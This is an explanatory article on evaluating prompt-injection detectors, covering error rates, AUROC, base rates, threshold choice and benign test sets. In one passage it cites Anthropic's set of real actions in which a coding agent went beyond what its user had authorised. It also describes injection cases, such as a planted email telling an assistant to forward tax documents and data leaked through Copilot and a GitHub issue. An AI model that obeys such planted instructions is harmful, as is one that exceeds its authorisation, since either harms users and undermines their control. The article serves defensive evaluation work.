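# How to evaluate prompt-injection detectors: error rates, delay and user confirmation

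## What is an injection detector, and what can it get wrong?

A prompt-injection detector is a program that screens what an AI system reads, or what the system is about to do, and flags anything that looks like an instruction planted by an attacker. Companies run detectors alongside assistants that read email, browse the web and edit files, because strangers write much of what those assistants read. A detector can miss an attack or flag harmless text. Evaluating one means measuring how often it makes each error, how much delay it adds and, where a person makes the final decision, how well that person decides.

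### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread email, and one message, sent by an attacker, tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it does something the user never asked for, using access the user granted for another purpose. This example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as an email search, reading what the tool returns (the tool output) and deciding on the next step. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the agent will read, to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

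Prompt injection can work because nothing in a language model's input reliably separates instructions from text that is only there to be read. An application typically joins its own instructions and the outside material into one string of text, as Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) describe in *PromptShield*, and the model continues that string. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text from a web form could run as a database command. Programmers learned to fix it with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent fix. On this view, a detector can lower the risk, but buyers should distrust any product whose maker claims to stop the attack altogether.

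Researchers have shown that prompt injection works on deployed products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several cases. In one, an attacker could extract a company's internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot just by sending an email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. In another, a message in a public GitHub issue led a coding agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

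A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to get round the model's own rules, for instance to obtain text that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party and compares the method to phishing. Jacob and colleagues point out that an injection doesn't have to ask for anything a model would normally refuse. It might ask an email assistant to forward a file, which is an ordinary task for such an assistant.

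Not everyone uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" this way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user and keeps "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that arrive through outside material, but it also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where users override the instructions of an application's designer. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison had earlier complained that people kept using one term for the other, and he argued that the two are different (Willison, 2024). The distinction matters when interpreting a detector's score, because a test set full of jailbreaks measures how well the detector spots users who misbehave, which is poor evidence of how well it would spot an injection hidden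 in an email. Jacob and colleagues also suspect that detectors that lump the two together raise more false alarms.

Kale and Vishwanath count text in a tool output as an injection when it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. A note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is therefore harmless, even though it is an instruction. Because this definition depends on the user's request as well as the text, the same sentence might be legitimate in one task and an injection in another. A detector that is given only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

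### Where a detector sits, and what it is made of

A detector can check the user's message, the tool outputs or the agent's proposed actions.

Injections are usually rare in users' messages. Few people try to attack themselves, so Jacob and colleagues treat ordinary chat as free of injections, and a flag there is nearly always a mistake. The exception is an application that pastes outside material into its request to the model. An application developer who screens only those requests has an easier job than a model provider who screens everybody's traffic, because the provider's detector must also avoid flagging an enormous volume of ordinary chat.

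Outside text enters an agent through tool outputs, and a detector can read each output before the agent does. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluates detectors in this position. In the email example, the detector would score the attacker's message when the email tool returned it. In a post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI says that putting an intermediary between an agent and the outside world is commonly called "AI firewalling".

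A check on the proposed action comes later, after the agent has read everything and just before it acts. Here the detector would examine an attempt to send tax documents to an unfamiliar address. Google's Chrome browser has a separate model that approves or rejects each action its agent proposes. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, that model receives only a description of the action and none of the unfiltered web content, so a planted instruction cannot reach it directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar check for a coding agent, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs. Because of this isolation, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a tool output or made it up.

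Both companies also screen incoming content, so their positions are compatible. A detector on tool outputs looks for planted instructions, while a check on actions looks for actions that the user did not authorise, whatever caused them.

Most detectors belong to one of these kinds:

- A small fine-tuned classifier is a compact language model whose developers trained it further on examples of attacks and harmless text; the fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.
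- A judge is a general-purpose model that receives a question, such as whether a tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for, and whose answer serves as the score.
- A probe is a simple classifier that reads the internal values a model computes while it processes text, which makes it cheap to run but requires access to those values.

### The four possible outcomes

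Detectors of every kind usually score each item and flag it if the score passes a chosen threshold. An item either carries an attack or doesn't, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. All the basic error rates come from counting the items with each outcome.

| | The item carries an attack | The item is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (a hit) | False positive (a false alarm) |
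| **Not flagged** | False negative (a miss) | True negative (a correct pass) |

"Positive" here means only that the detector raised a flag, and "benign" means only that the item contains no injection. A rude or fraudulent email counts as benign if it contains no instructions for the assistant.

Liu gives an example of a false positive from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. The user asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation, and PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, gives that line a score of 1.00, the top of its scale. If the system discards flagged outputs, the task fails although no attacker was involved. A miss would occur if an attacker wrote the description of a calendar event and the detector scored it below the threshold. The agent would then read it like any other event.

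An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the agent may ignore the injected instruction. When Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models in AgentDojo with one standard form of injection, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs. The damage therefore depends on the agent as well as the detector's miss rate.

Most published results use four rates:

- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags: true positives divided by all attacks. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and detection rate.
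- The **miss rate** is the share of attacks that the detector does not flag, so it equals 1 minus the TPR. Many papers call it the false negative rate, or FNR.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of benign items that the detector flags: false positives divided by all benign items. Some authors call it the false-alarm rate, and others report specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are attacks: true positives divided by everything flagged. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

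The FPR and precision are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. The FPR is the share of benign items that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Some statisticians also use FPR to mean "false positive risk", which is the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. A reader who sees "5% FPR" in an unfamiliar document therefore needs to know the denominator to interpret the number.

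Error rates also depend on what the author counted as a positive. Anthropic reports a 17% false negative rate for the action check in Claude Code, its coding agent, on a set of 52 real dangerous actions. In each case the agent was trying to help and went beyond what its user had authorised, with no attacker involved. The figure measures how often the check misses overeager actions, so comparing it with a miss rate for injected emails would be a mistake.

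### A worked example

Suppose a company's assistant handles 5,000 tasks a day, each with 20 tool outputs, so the detector screens 100,000 outputs a day. Ten of them contain an injection and 99,990 are benign. The numbers are invented, and in real traffic nobody would know about the ten injections in advance, but they let us convert each rate into a number of outputs.

Suppose the detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 8 of the 10 injected outputs and misses 2. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign outputs and passes the remaining 98,990 or so.

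| | Injected | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 98,990 | 98,992 |
| **Total** | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The TPR (8 of 10) and the miss rate (2 of 10) come from the column of injected outputs, and the FPR (1,000 of 99,990) comes from the column of benign ones. Precision comes from the top row (8 of 1,008, or about 0.8%). That row includes outputs from both columns, so precision also depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that carries an attack (here 10 in 100,000).

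The table counts tool outputs, so it does not show how many of the 5,000 tasks contain a false alarm. The 1,000 flagged benign outputs might be concentrated in a few hundred tasks that all use a tool whose outputs often trigger false alarms, or spread across many more tasks.

### Time and people

Two detectors could have identical entries in this table but differ in how long they delay the agent. A detector built on a large language model takes on the order of a second per item, according to Kale and Vishwanath. If the company's assistant read its 20 outputs one after another and waited a second for each verdict, every task would take 20 seconds longer, including the thousands of tasks that involve no attack.

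Engineers can reduce the wait by running the detector alongside other work. Chrome's injection classifier, as Parker describes, runs in parallel with the model that plans the agent's next action. Another common design runs a fast check first and sends only the flagged items to a slower one. With the numbers above, the slow check would then run about 1,008 times a day instead of 100,000. It can correct the fast check's false alarms, but not the two injections that the fast check missed, because only flagged items reach it.

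Some systems stop after a flag and ask the user what to do, and many agents ask for confirmation before a purchase or an outgoing email whether or not a detector has flagged anything. OpenAI advises users to check that such an action is correct and that any information it would share is appropriate, but people do not always check that closely. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the 93% figure does not measure how many approvals were mistakes. Still, a user who is used to clicking yes may also approve a request to forward tax documents to an attacker. If the detector had flagged the attacker's email beforehand, that flag would count as a true positive even though the documents were sent.

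## Which numbers describe the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks?

The detector in the worked example caught 80% of attacks (its TPR) and flagged 1% of benign outputs (its FPR). Both rates depend on the detector's threshold, so this pair of numbers describes its performance at only one threshold. Researchers use several scores to summarise performance across thresholds, but some can make a detector look good when it would be useless in practice.

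### Moving the threshold

With a higher threshold, a detector flags only the items with the highest scores, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues measured this trade-off on PromptGuard, a detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in their test set and flagged 2.9% of the benign items. At 0.999, it caught 17.0% and flagged 1.8%. To flag only about 1% of benign items, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where PromptGuard caught 12.8% of attacks. Each of these pairs of rates is an operating point. Since 1.8% of benign items scored above 0.999, such a score doesn't mean that an item is 99.9% certain to be an attack.

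The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's operating points, one for each possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing, to the top-right corner, where the threshold is below every score and it flags everything. Flagging items at random would put a detector on the straight diagonal between these corners. A good detector's curve climbs steeply from the bottom left because, as the threshold falls, the detector flags many attacks before it flags many harmless items.

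Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve, so some targets can't be met at any threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, includes a set of harmless texts that detectors tend to mistake for attacks. For one fine-tuned detector, no threshold brought the FPR on those texts down to 5% and still let the detector catch at least half of the attacks. It missed this target even though *PIDS-Bench* searched for the threshold on the test items themselves, using the correct labels.

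### Why most flags are false when attacks are rare

Attacks make up a tiny share of most traffic, so even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than true flags. In the worked example, false alarms outnumbered true flags by about 1,000 to 8, so precision was only 0.8%. If the company raises the threshold until the detector catches 65% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, false alarms fall to about 100 a day and the detector catches an average of 6.5 attacks a day. Precision rises to only about 6%.

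The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

precision = (attack share × TPR) ÷ (attack share × TPR + benign share × FPR)

The number of true flags for each false one equals the number of attacks per benign item multiplied by TPR ÷ FPR. The company's traffic has one attack per 9,999 benign outputs, so to get as many true flags as false ones, it would need a TPR 9,999 times the FPR. With a TPR of 80%, the FPR would have to be 0.008%, or about 8 false alarms a day.

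Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test for it. Axelsson imagined a small network whose computers write a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

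A detector that caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day on this network, and about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate affects precision much less. At the stricter FPR, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a detector is how well it suppresses false alarms. In the published results he reviewed, several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his target.

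Axelsson cared about precision because a person had to respond to the alarms. His network had a single security officer, who probably had other duties. He judged from studies of operators in power stations and factories that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He knew of no similar experiments on intrusion detection and acknowledged that his base rates were subjective.

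With an agent, false alarms make people lose trust in the detector only if somebody reviews the flags. If the company's software automatically discards every flagged output, the harm is the work that fails because a harmless output was discarded, so the number of false alarms matters more than the precision. A hundred discarded outputs a day might be tolerable for a service that handles 5,000 tasks, but a security officer who received the same hundred alarms, nearly all of them false, might soon stop reading them.

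Published precision figures usually come from test sets with a much higher share of attacks than real traffic, which raises the figures. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated precision is 89% with 9 benign items per injection. At the same threshold, it falls to 7% with 999 benign items per injection, a ratio the paper describes as realistic.

### What each summary score leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. In the worked example, 8 hits and about 98,990 correct passes give an accuracy of 99.0%. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would misclassify only the ten attacks. The share of passed outputs that are harmless can mislead in a similar way. It is 99.998% for this detector, but 99.99% of outputs were harmless before screening.

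The F1 score combines precision with recall (the TPR). It equals twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. A program that never flags anything can't get a good F1. F1 varies with the base rate because precision does. On a test set that is half attacks, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 0.88. In the company's traffic, the same detector has an F1 of 0.016. Some papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign items.

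F1 and accuracy require a threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or just AUC in many papers) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign item. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random scores. The proportion of attacks in the test set doesn't change it.

The weakness of AUROC is that it gives equal weight to every FPR, including rates at which nobody would run a detector. The range from 0% to 1% FPR contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. A detector that caught no attacks below 1% FPR and every attack above it would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

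The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is measured on a graph of precision against recall. When attacks are rare, false alarms greatly lower precision and therefore AUPRC. AUPRC also depends on the share of attacks in the test set, and a detector that assigned random scores would have an AUPRC close to that share. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used one test set in which 109 of 149 prompts were attacks, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.73. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an average AUPRC of 0.95 on that set, but caught only 28% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

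TPR at a fixed FPR is the height of the ROC curve at one point. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags a stated share of benign items (the FPR), often 1% or 0.1%, and reports the share of attacks it catches (the TPR). Of the scores in this section, this one is closest to what a company would experience, if the benign test items resemble its own traffic and are numerous enough to measure such a low rate. It doesn't show how the detector would perform at any other FPR, even a slightly higher or lower one.

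### How a high AUROC can go with poor detection

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a 2025 page in the company's guardrail documentation, lists results for six models used as a judge that compares an agent's tool calls and tool outputs with the user's request. GPT-4.1 nano is an extreme case, with an AUROC of 0.943 but a recall of zero at an FPR of 1%.

If the scores of attacks and of benign items followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.943 would correspond to a TPR of only about 46% at an FPR of 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares this kind of prediction with measured results for jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal values. For several families of attack with a high AUROC, the detectors caught substantially fewer attacks at the chosen FPR than predicted.

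OpenAI's table gives GPT-4.1 nano a recall of zero at 1% FPR, but the same page gives it a precision of 98.2% at 80% recall, on a test set of 500 positive and 500 benign cases. That precision implies seven or eight false alarms, or an FPR of about 1.5%. Recall therefore seems to jump from zero to at least 80% somewhere between 1% and 1.5% FPR. The model may give its highest score to so many items that even the strictest threshold flags more than 1% of the benign cases. Jacob and colleagues entered a TPR of 0% for some detectors for this reason. A company with a firm limit of 1% could not use this judge, but it might suit one that could accept 1.5%. *Beyond AUROC* also found TPRs that changed sharply over a narrow range of FPRs, so testers should report TPR at several low FPRs.

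The default model in OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4.1 mini, does much better, with an AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 98.6% at 1% FPR. Its precision in the table is 100% at 95% recall, but half of the test cases are positives. OpenAI generated the cases synthetically, and the positives include any action unrelated to the user's request, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the model kept its 98.6% recall and 1% FPR in the worked example, it would raise about 10 true flags and 1,000 false ones a day, a precision of about 1%.

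Jacob and colleagues made an early case for testing detectors at low FPRs in January 2025. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to create a detector called PromptShield, and compared it with earlier detectors on about 24,000 test items. At an FPR of 0.1%, PromptShield caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors at that rate, caught 9.4%. The table shows their results for PromptShield and three of the earlier detectors.

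| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The lead switches to PromptGuard at 0.1% and back to InjecGuard at 0.05%. The choice between them therefore depends on the FPR at which the detector will run.

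AUROC can also make large differences look small when it is close to 1. When Jacob and colleagues trained PromptShield on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000, its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.981, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 65.3% to 28.1%.

PromptShield's lead may be smaller on other test sets. Its developers trained it on one part of their benchmark and tested it on another. The two parts used different source texts and attack phrases but shared several attack templates, and the competing detectors were not trained on the benchmark. Results also vary greatly between test sets. PromptGuard's developers had reported a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 12.8% here. Still, the comparison shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can miss nine out of ten attacks at a false alarm rate that a busy service might require.

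Akinrele and Gowda found a similar disagreement between scores on a set of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections. The detector with the best macro-F1 (0.73) caught about 6% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Another of their detectors had a lower macro-F1 (0.64) but caught about 12%.

### Choosing an operating point by its cost

The best operating point depends on how much each kind of error costs. A share of traffic equal to the benign share × FPR produces false alarms, and a share equal to the attack share × miss rate produces misses. Multiplying each by its cost gives the quantity to minimise:

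average cost per item = (cost of a false alarm × benign share × FPR) + (cost of a miss × attack share × miss rate)

Suppose the company lowers its threshold slightly. The FPR rises a little, which adds a cost equal to the cost of a false alarm × benign share × the rise in FPR. The TPR rises as well, which saves the cost of a miss × attack share × the rise in TPR. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger than the added cost. On a smooth ROC curve that becomes flatter towards the right, the best operating point is where the two are equal. The slope of the curve at that point, meaning the rise in TPR divided by the rise in FPR, is:

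slope = (cost of a false alarm × benign share) ÷ (cost of a miss × attack share)

When attacks are rare, the benign share is many times the attack share, so the required slope is steep. A ROC curve is steep near its left edge, so the best point is there, where the FPR is low. If each miss does more harm, the required slope is flatter and the best point moves right, towards more false alarms.

In the worked example, if a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the required slope is about 10. The company can choose a threshold with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 0.1%, or one with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Moving from the first threshold to the second raises the TPR by 15 percentage points and the FPR by 0.9, a slope of about 17. That is steeper than 10, so the company should accept the extra false alarms. The daily totals confirm this and show how the answer changes if a miss costs less.

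| Cost of one miss | No detector | 65% TPR, 0.1% FPR | 80% TPR, 1% FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $1,000 | $450 | $1,200 |
| $600 | $6,000 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,600 | $3,000 |

If a missed attack costs $100, the threshold that catches 80% of attacks costs the company more than having no detector. The two thresholds cost the same when a missed attack costs 600 times as much as a false alarm.

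Companies rarely know these costs. A false alarm might do almost no harm if the agent finds the information elsewhere, or it might lose the company a customer. The formula also assigns the same cost to the thousandth false alarm of the day as to the first. If Axelsson was right about security officers, that assumption fails when people review the flags, because too many false alarms teach them to ignore the real ones too.

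The cost of a miss depends on whether the agent follows the injection and on what the agent can access. If one in five missed injections succeeded (a rate within the range Kale and Vishwanath measured) and each success caused $5,000 of damage, the average miss would cost $1,000. This average is hard to estimate when most successful attacks do little harm but a rare one leaks an entire customer database.

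The attack share is uncertain too, and it can change when attackers learn that a product is worth targeting. If the company received one injection a day instead of ten, a miss would have to do about 6,000 times as much harm as a false alarm for the looser threshold to be worthwhile. In an earlier version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson noted that choosing an optimal threshold requires knowing how the measured features are distributed both in normal operation and under attack. Few people who deploy a detector have that information.

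The break-even ratio is still useful because the company doesn't need to know exactly how bad each error is. It only has to judge whether a miss is clearly more or less than 600 times as bad as a false alarm, then check whether the answer holds for other plausible attack rates.

The best threshold also depends on what the system does after a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. If the company sent flagged outputs to a second check instead of discarding them, each false alarm would probably do less harm, and a lower threshold might be better.

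### Fixing the threshold before the test

Testers should choose the threshold on different data from the data they use to report results. The usual practice is to build the detector on a training set, choose the threshold on a validation set and measure the results on a test set. A tester who chooses the threshold using the test scores can usually get an FPR of almost exactly 1% on the test set. A company running the detector must choose its threshold from past data, and the FPR on new traffic may differ. If the FPR turned out to be 3% instead of 1%, the company in the example would have 3,000 false alarms a day, and the published TPR at 1% FPR would no longer describe its detector.

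Several of the results above don't meet this standard. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds for PromptShield and its competitors on their test data. They wrote that they should have used validation data, and they recommended that others do so. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign items he used for testing and acknowledged that this favours the detectors. Akinrele and Gowda chose the thresholds for their macro-F1 scores on validation data and then froze them, but they read their TPRs at 1% FPR from the test sets' ROC curves, which also favours the detectors.

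A stricter test would set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on validation data, freeze it, and then report both the TPR and the FPR on the test set. A test FPR of 2.5%, for example, would show that the threshold does not transfer well to new data. Jacob and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, setting thresholds on text from applications and then applying them to ordinary chat. A version of PromptShield trained without chat data raised considerably more false alarms on chat than the version trained with some.

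Comparing detectors at their default thresholds can mislead, because developers choose those defaults in different ways. PromptGuard's default is 0.5, and the example configuration in OpenAI's documentation uses 0.7. Suppose that, at their defaults, one detector catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, and another catches 70% at an FPR of 0.5%. These figures don't show which detector is better at separating attacks from harmless text. With a lower threshold, the second might catch 90% at an FPR of 5%. Adjusting the thresholds so that both detectors have the same FPR makes their detection rates comparable.

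Even for a single detector, the same threshold can give different error rates on different material. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents DeFuse, a detector that divides a document into many short windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. A document of 2,000 words has 402 windows. If each window in a harmless document of that length independently had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the document would have a 98% chance of being flagged. In the paper's tests with a threshold of 0.5, the FPR rose with document length. The AUROC was still 0.998 for documents of 2,000 words, so DeFuse ranked attacks above harmless documents very well, but the threshold was unsuitable for long documents. The paper concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold measures the choice of threshold rather than how well the detector works.

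A detector that checks 402 independent windows per document would need an FPR of about 0.0025% per window, or one false alarm in 40,000 benign windows, to keep the FPR for whole documents at 1%. A developer who tuned the threshold on short emails would therefore need to adjust it before screening long reports.

Results at the default threshold still matter to anyone who will use a detector without adjusting it. Liu reports them alongside the TPR at 1% FPR, so readers can see how much of a detector's poor performance comes from its default threshold.

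## What belongs in the benign test set?

A detector's FPR depends on the benign items it is tested on. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) ran the detector ProtectAI v2 on three collections of harmless text. It flagged 2.8% of the first, 24.8% of the second and 43.4% of the third. The table gives their results for five detectors, with accuracy on harmless text converted into the share flagged.

| Detector | PINT (benign part) | WildGuard (benign part) | NotInject | Attacks caught |
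|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 53.1% | 93.3% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.8% | 24.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 4.6% | 23.9% | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 0.8% | 17.4% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PINT is a test set from the security company Lakera, WildGuard is a benchmark for moderation tools, and NotInject is a set of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. The last column shows each detector's average TPR across two sets of attacks.

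The ranking depends on the test set. LakeraGuard, Lakera's own product, has the lowest FPR on Lakera's test set, but LlamaGuard 3 has a lower FPR than LakeraGuard on the other two. LakeraGuard flags 0.8% of the harmless prompts in Lakera's set and 17% of those in WildGuard's, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would not expect so many false positives on the second.

PromptGuard's figures are far above the 2.9% that Jacob and colleagues measured at its default threshold. The benign items differed, and the definition of a "flag" may have differed too. PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues noticed that it labelled even "hello!" as an injection and, after consulting its developers, counted only the "jailbreak" label as a flag. Counting both labels would give a much higher FPR for the same model. A published FPR should come with the threshold,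 the output that counts as a flag and a description of the benign items.

### Kinds of harmless text

For a model provider, ordinary conversation is the most important part of the benign test set. Jacob and colleagues set PromptShield's thresholds on application text. At the strictest one, the version trained without chat data flagged 0.05% of benign application requests but 0.32% of chats. The version trained with chat data flagged 0.06% of chats.

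Application prompts are harder in one respect, because they contain legitimate instructions. A developer might write "summarise the following passage" and paste a customer's document underneath. A detector that reads the whole request has to accept the developer's instruction and still flag any instruction an attacker has put in the document.

Documentation is full of commands for human readers. Installation guides include instructions to delete a folder, run a script or disregard a warning. Recipes, safety procedures and meeting notes also use imperatives, so a detector that associates imperatives with attacks will flag many of these harmless texts.

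Security text often quotes attacks word for word. An article about prompt injection might quote the email that leaked a company's data, and a support ticket might include the message that a customer found suspicious. Such text is benign because the writer is quoting the instruction to inform a reader, but an agent might obey it anyway. A company that would rather block quoted attacks could label them as attacks, as long as it states that rule and reports the results separately.

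For an agent, the most relevant material is the deployment's own tool outputs, such as database records, calendar entries, error messages and one-line confirmations like the password message that PIGuard scored at 1.00. Many test sets contain no tool outputs. Jacob and colleagues left tool calls out of their benchmark, and NotInject consists of short sentences. Researchers have measured false alarms on tool outputs in simulated environments such as AgentDojo and τ-bench, but a company's own logs are closer to what its detector will process.

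The overall FPR depends on the mix of these materials. Suppose that 90% of the outputs in the worked example are short records and 10% are pages of documentation, and that the detector flags 0.2% of the records and 8% of the pages. The overall FPR is then about 1%, and documentation causes more than four-fifths of the false alarms. If customers began using the assistant mainly to read manuals, the FPR would rise towards 8% without any change to the detector. If testers report a separate FPR for each kind of text, readers can weight the figures by their own traffic.

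### Over-defence and NotInject

Li and Liu use "over-defence" for the tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in injections. A typical example would be flagging a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. A detector's developers may never notice the problem if "ignore" appears mostly in attacks in their training data.

To build NotInject, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in separate collections of attacks and benign prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini helped discard irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the chosen words. After another check by a language model and a manual review, the set had 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words. The published version,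 *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 339 sentences. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* describes the PIGuard detector as the renamed successor to InjecGuard.

The results showed that several popular detectors relied heavily on vocabulary. PromptGuard flagged nearly every sentence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Because the set contains no attacks, a detector that flags nothing scores 100%. The 50% expected from random guessing, which Li and Liu use for comparison, is therefore a poor baseline for ProtectAI v2's overall accuracy of 57%. LlamaGuard 3 raised only one false alarm in 339 sentences, but it caught only 28% of attacks. A NotInject score therefore means little without the detector's TPR at the same threshold.

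Li and Liu found the same trade-off in their training experiments. They reduced InjecGuard's over-defence by adding harmless sentences built around words that an earlier version of the model had wrongly flagged.

| Harmless sentences added | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Some of this improvement could come from the model assigning lower scores to every input. Comparing results at a fixed FPR would show whether it does.

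InjecGuard's result on NotInject probably also overstates how well the training method works on other data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added training sentences from the same prompt that Li and Liu used to create NotInject, again with one, two or three chosen words per sentence. The method cut false alarms from 35.7% to 12.7% on NotInject, but only from 12.1% to 8.9% on a separate set of difficult benign items from PINT.

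Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety classifiers, and the worst of them, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the 339 sentences. The number of trigger words may not explain all of Granite's increase, because the topics also differ. Li and Liu count 58 everyday questions among the 113 sentences with one trigger word but only 19 among those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

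NotInject can reveal a detector's bias towards certain words, but it can't predict the detector's FPR in use. Its sentences are deliberately difficult, so a detector that flags 43% of them might flag far fewer ordinary emails. A perfect score doesn't rule out other weaknesses, such as flagging short confirmations or long tables. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

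### A retrieval test with 69% false alarms

Rai (2026) tested detectors on retrieved documents in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question and gives that text to the model. Prompt-Guard-86M, the Meta detector called PromptGuard above, caught 90% of the attacks but flagged 69% of the benign documents. At that rate, an assistant that discarded flagged documents would lose most of the benign documents it retrieved.

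Rai used a large language model to generate records that each pair a user's question with a retrieved text. A larger model from a different family then labelled every record without seeing the original label. The two labels matched on 95% of the 5,233 records. The main test contained only records with matching labels: 342 safe records, 311 attacks and 6 borderline cases.

Rai attributes the false alarms to "context-blindness". Prompt-Guard-86M received the document without the user's question, and Rai argues that it could not distinguish ordinary instructional text from an injected command. A sentence about deleting previous output is harmless in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article.

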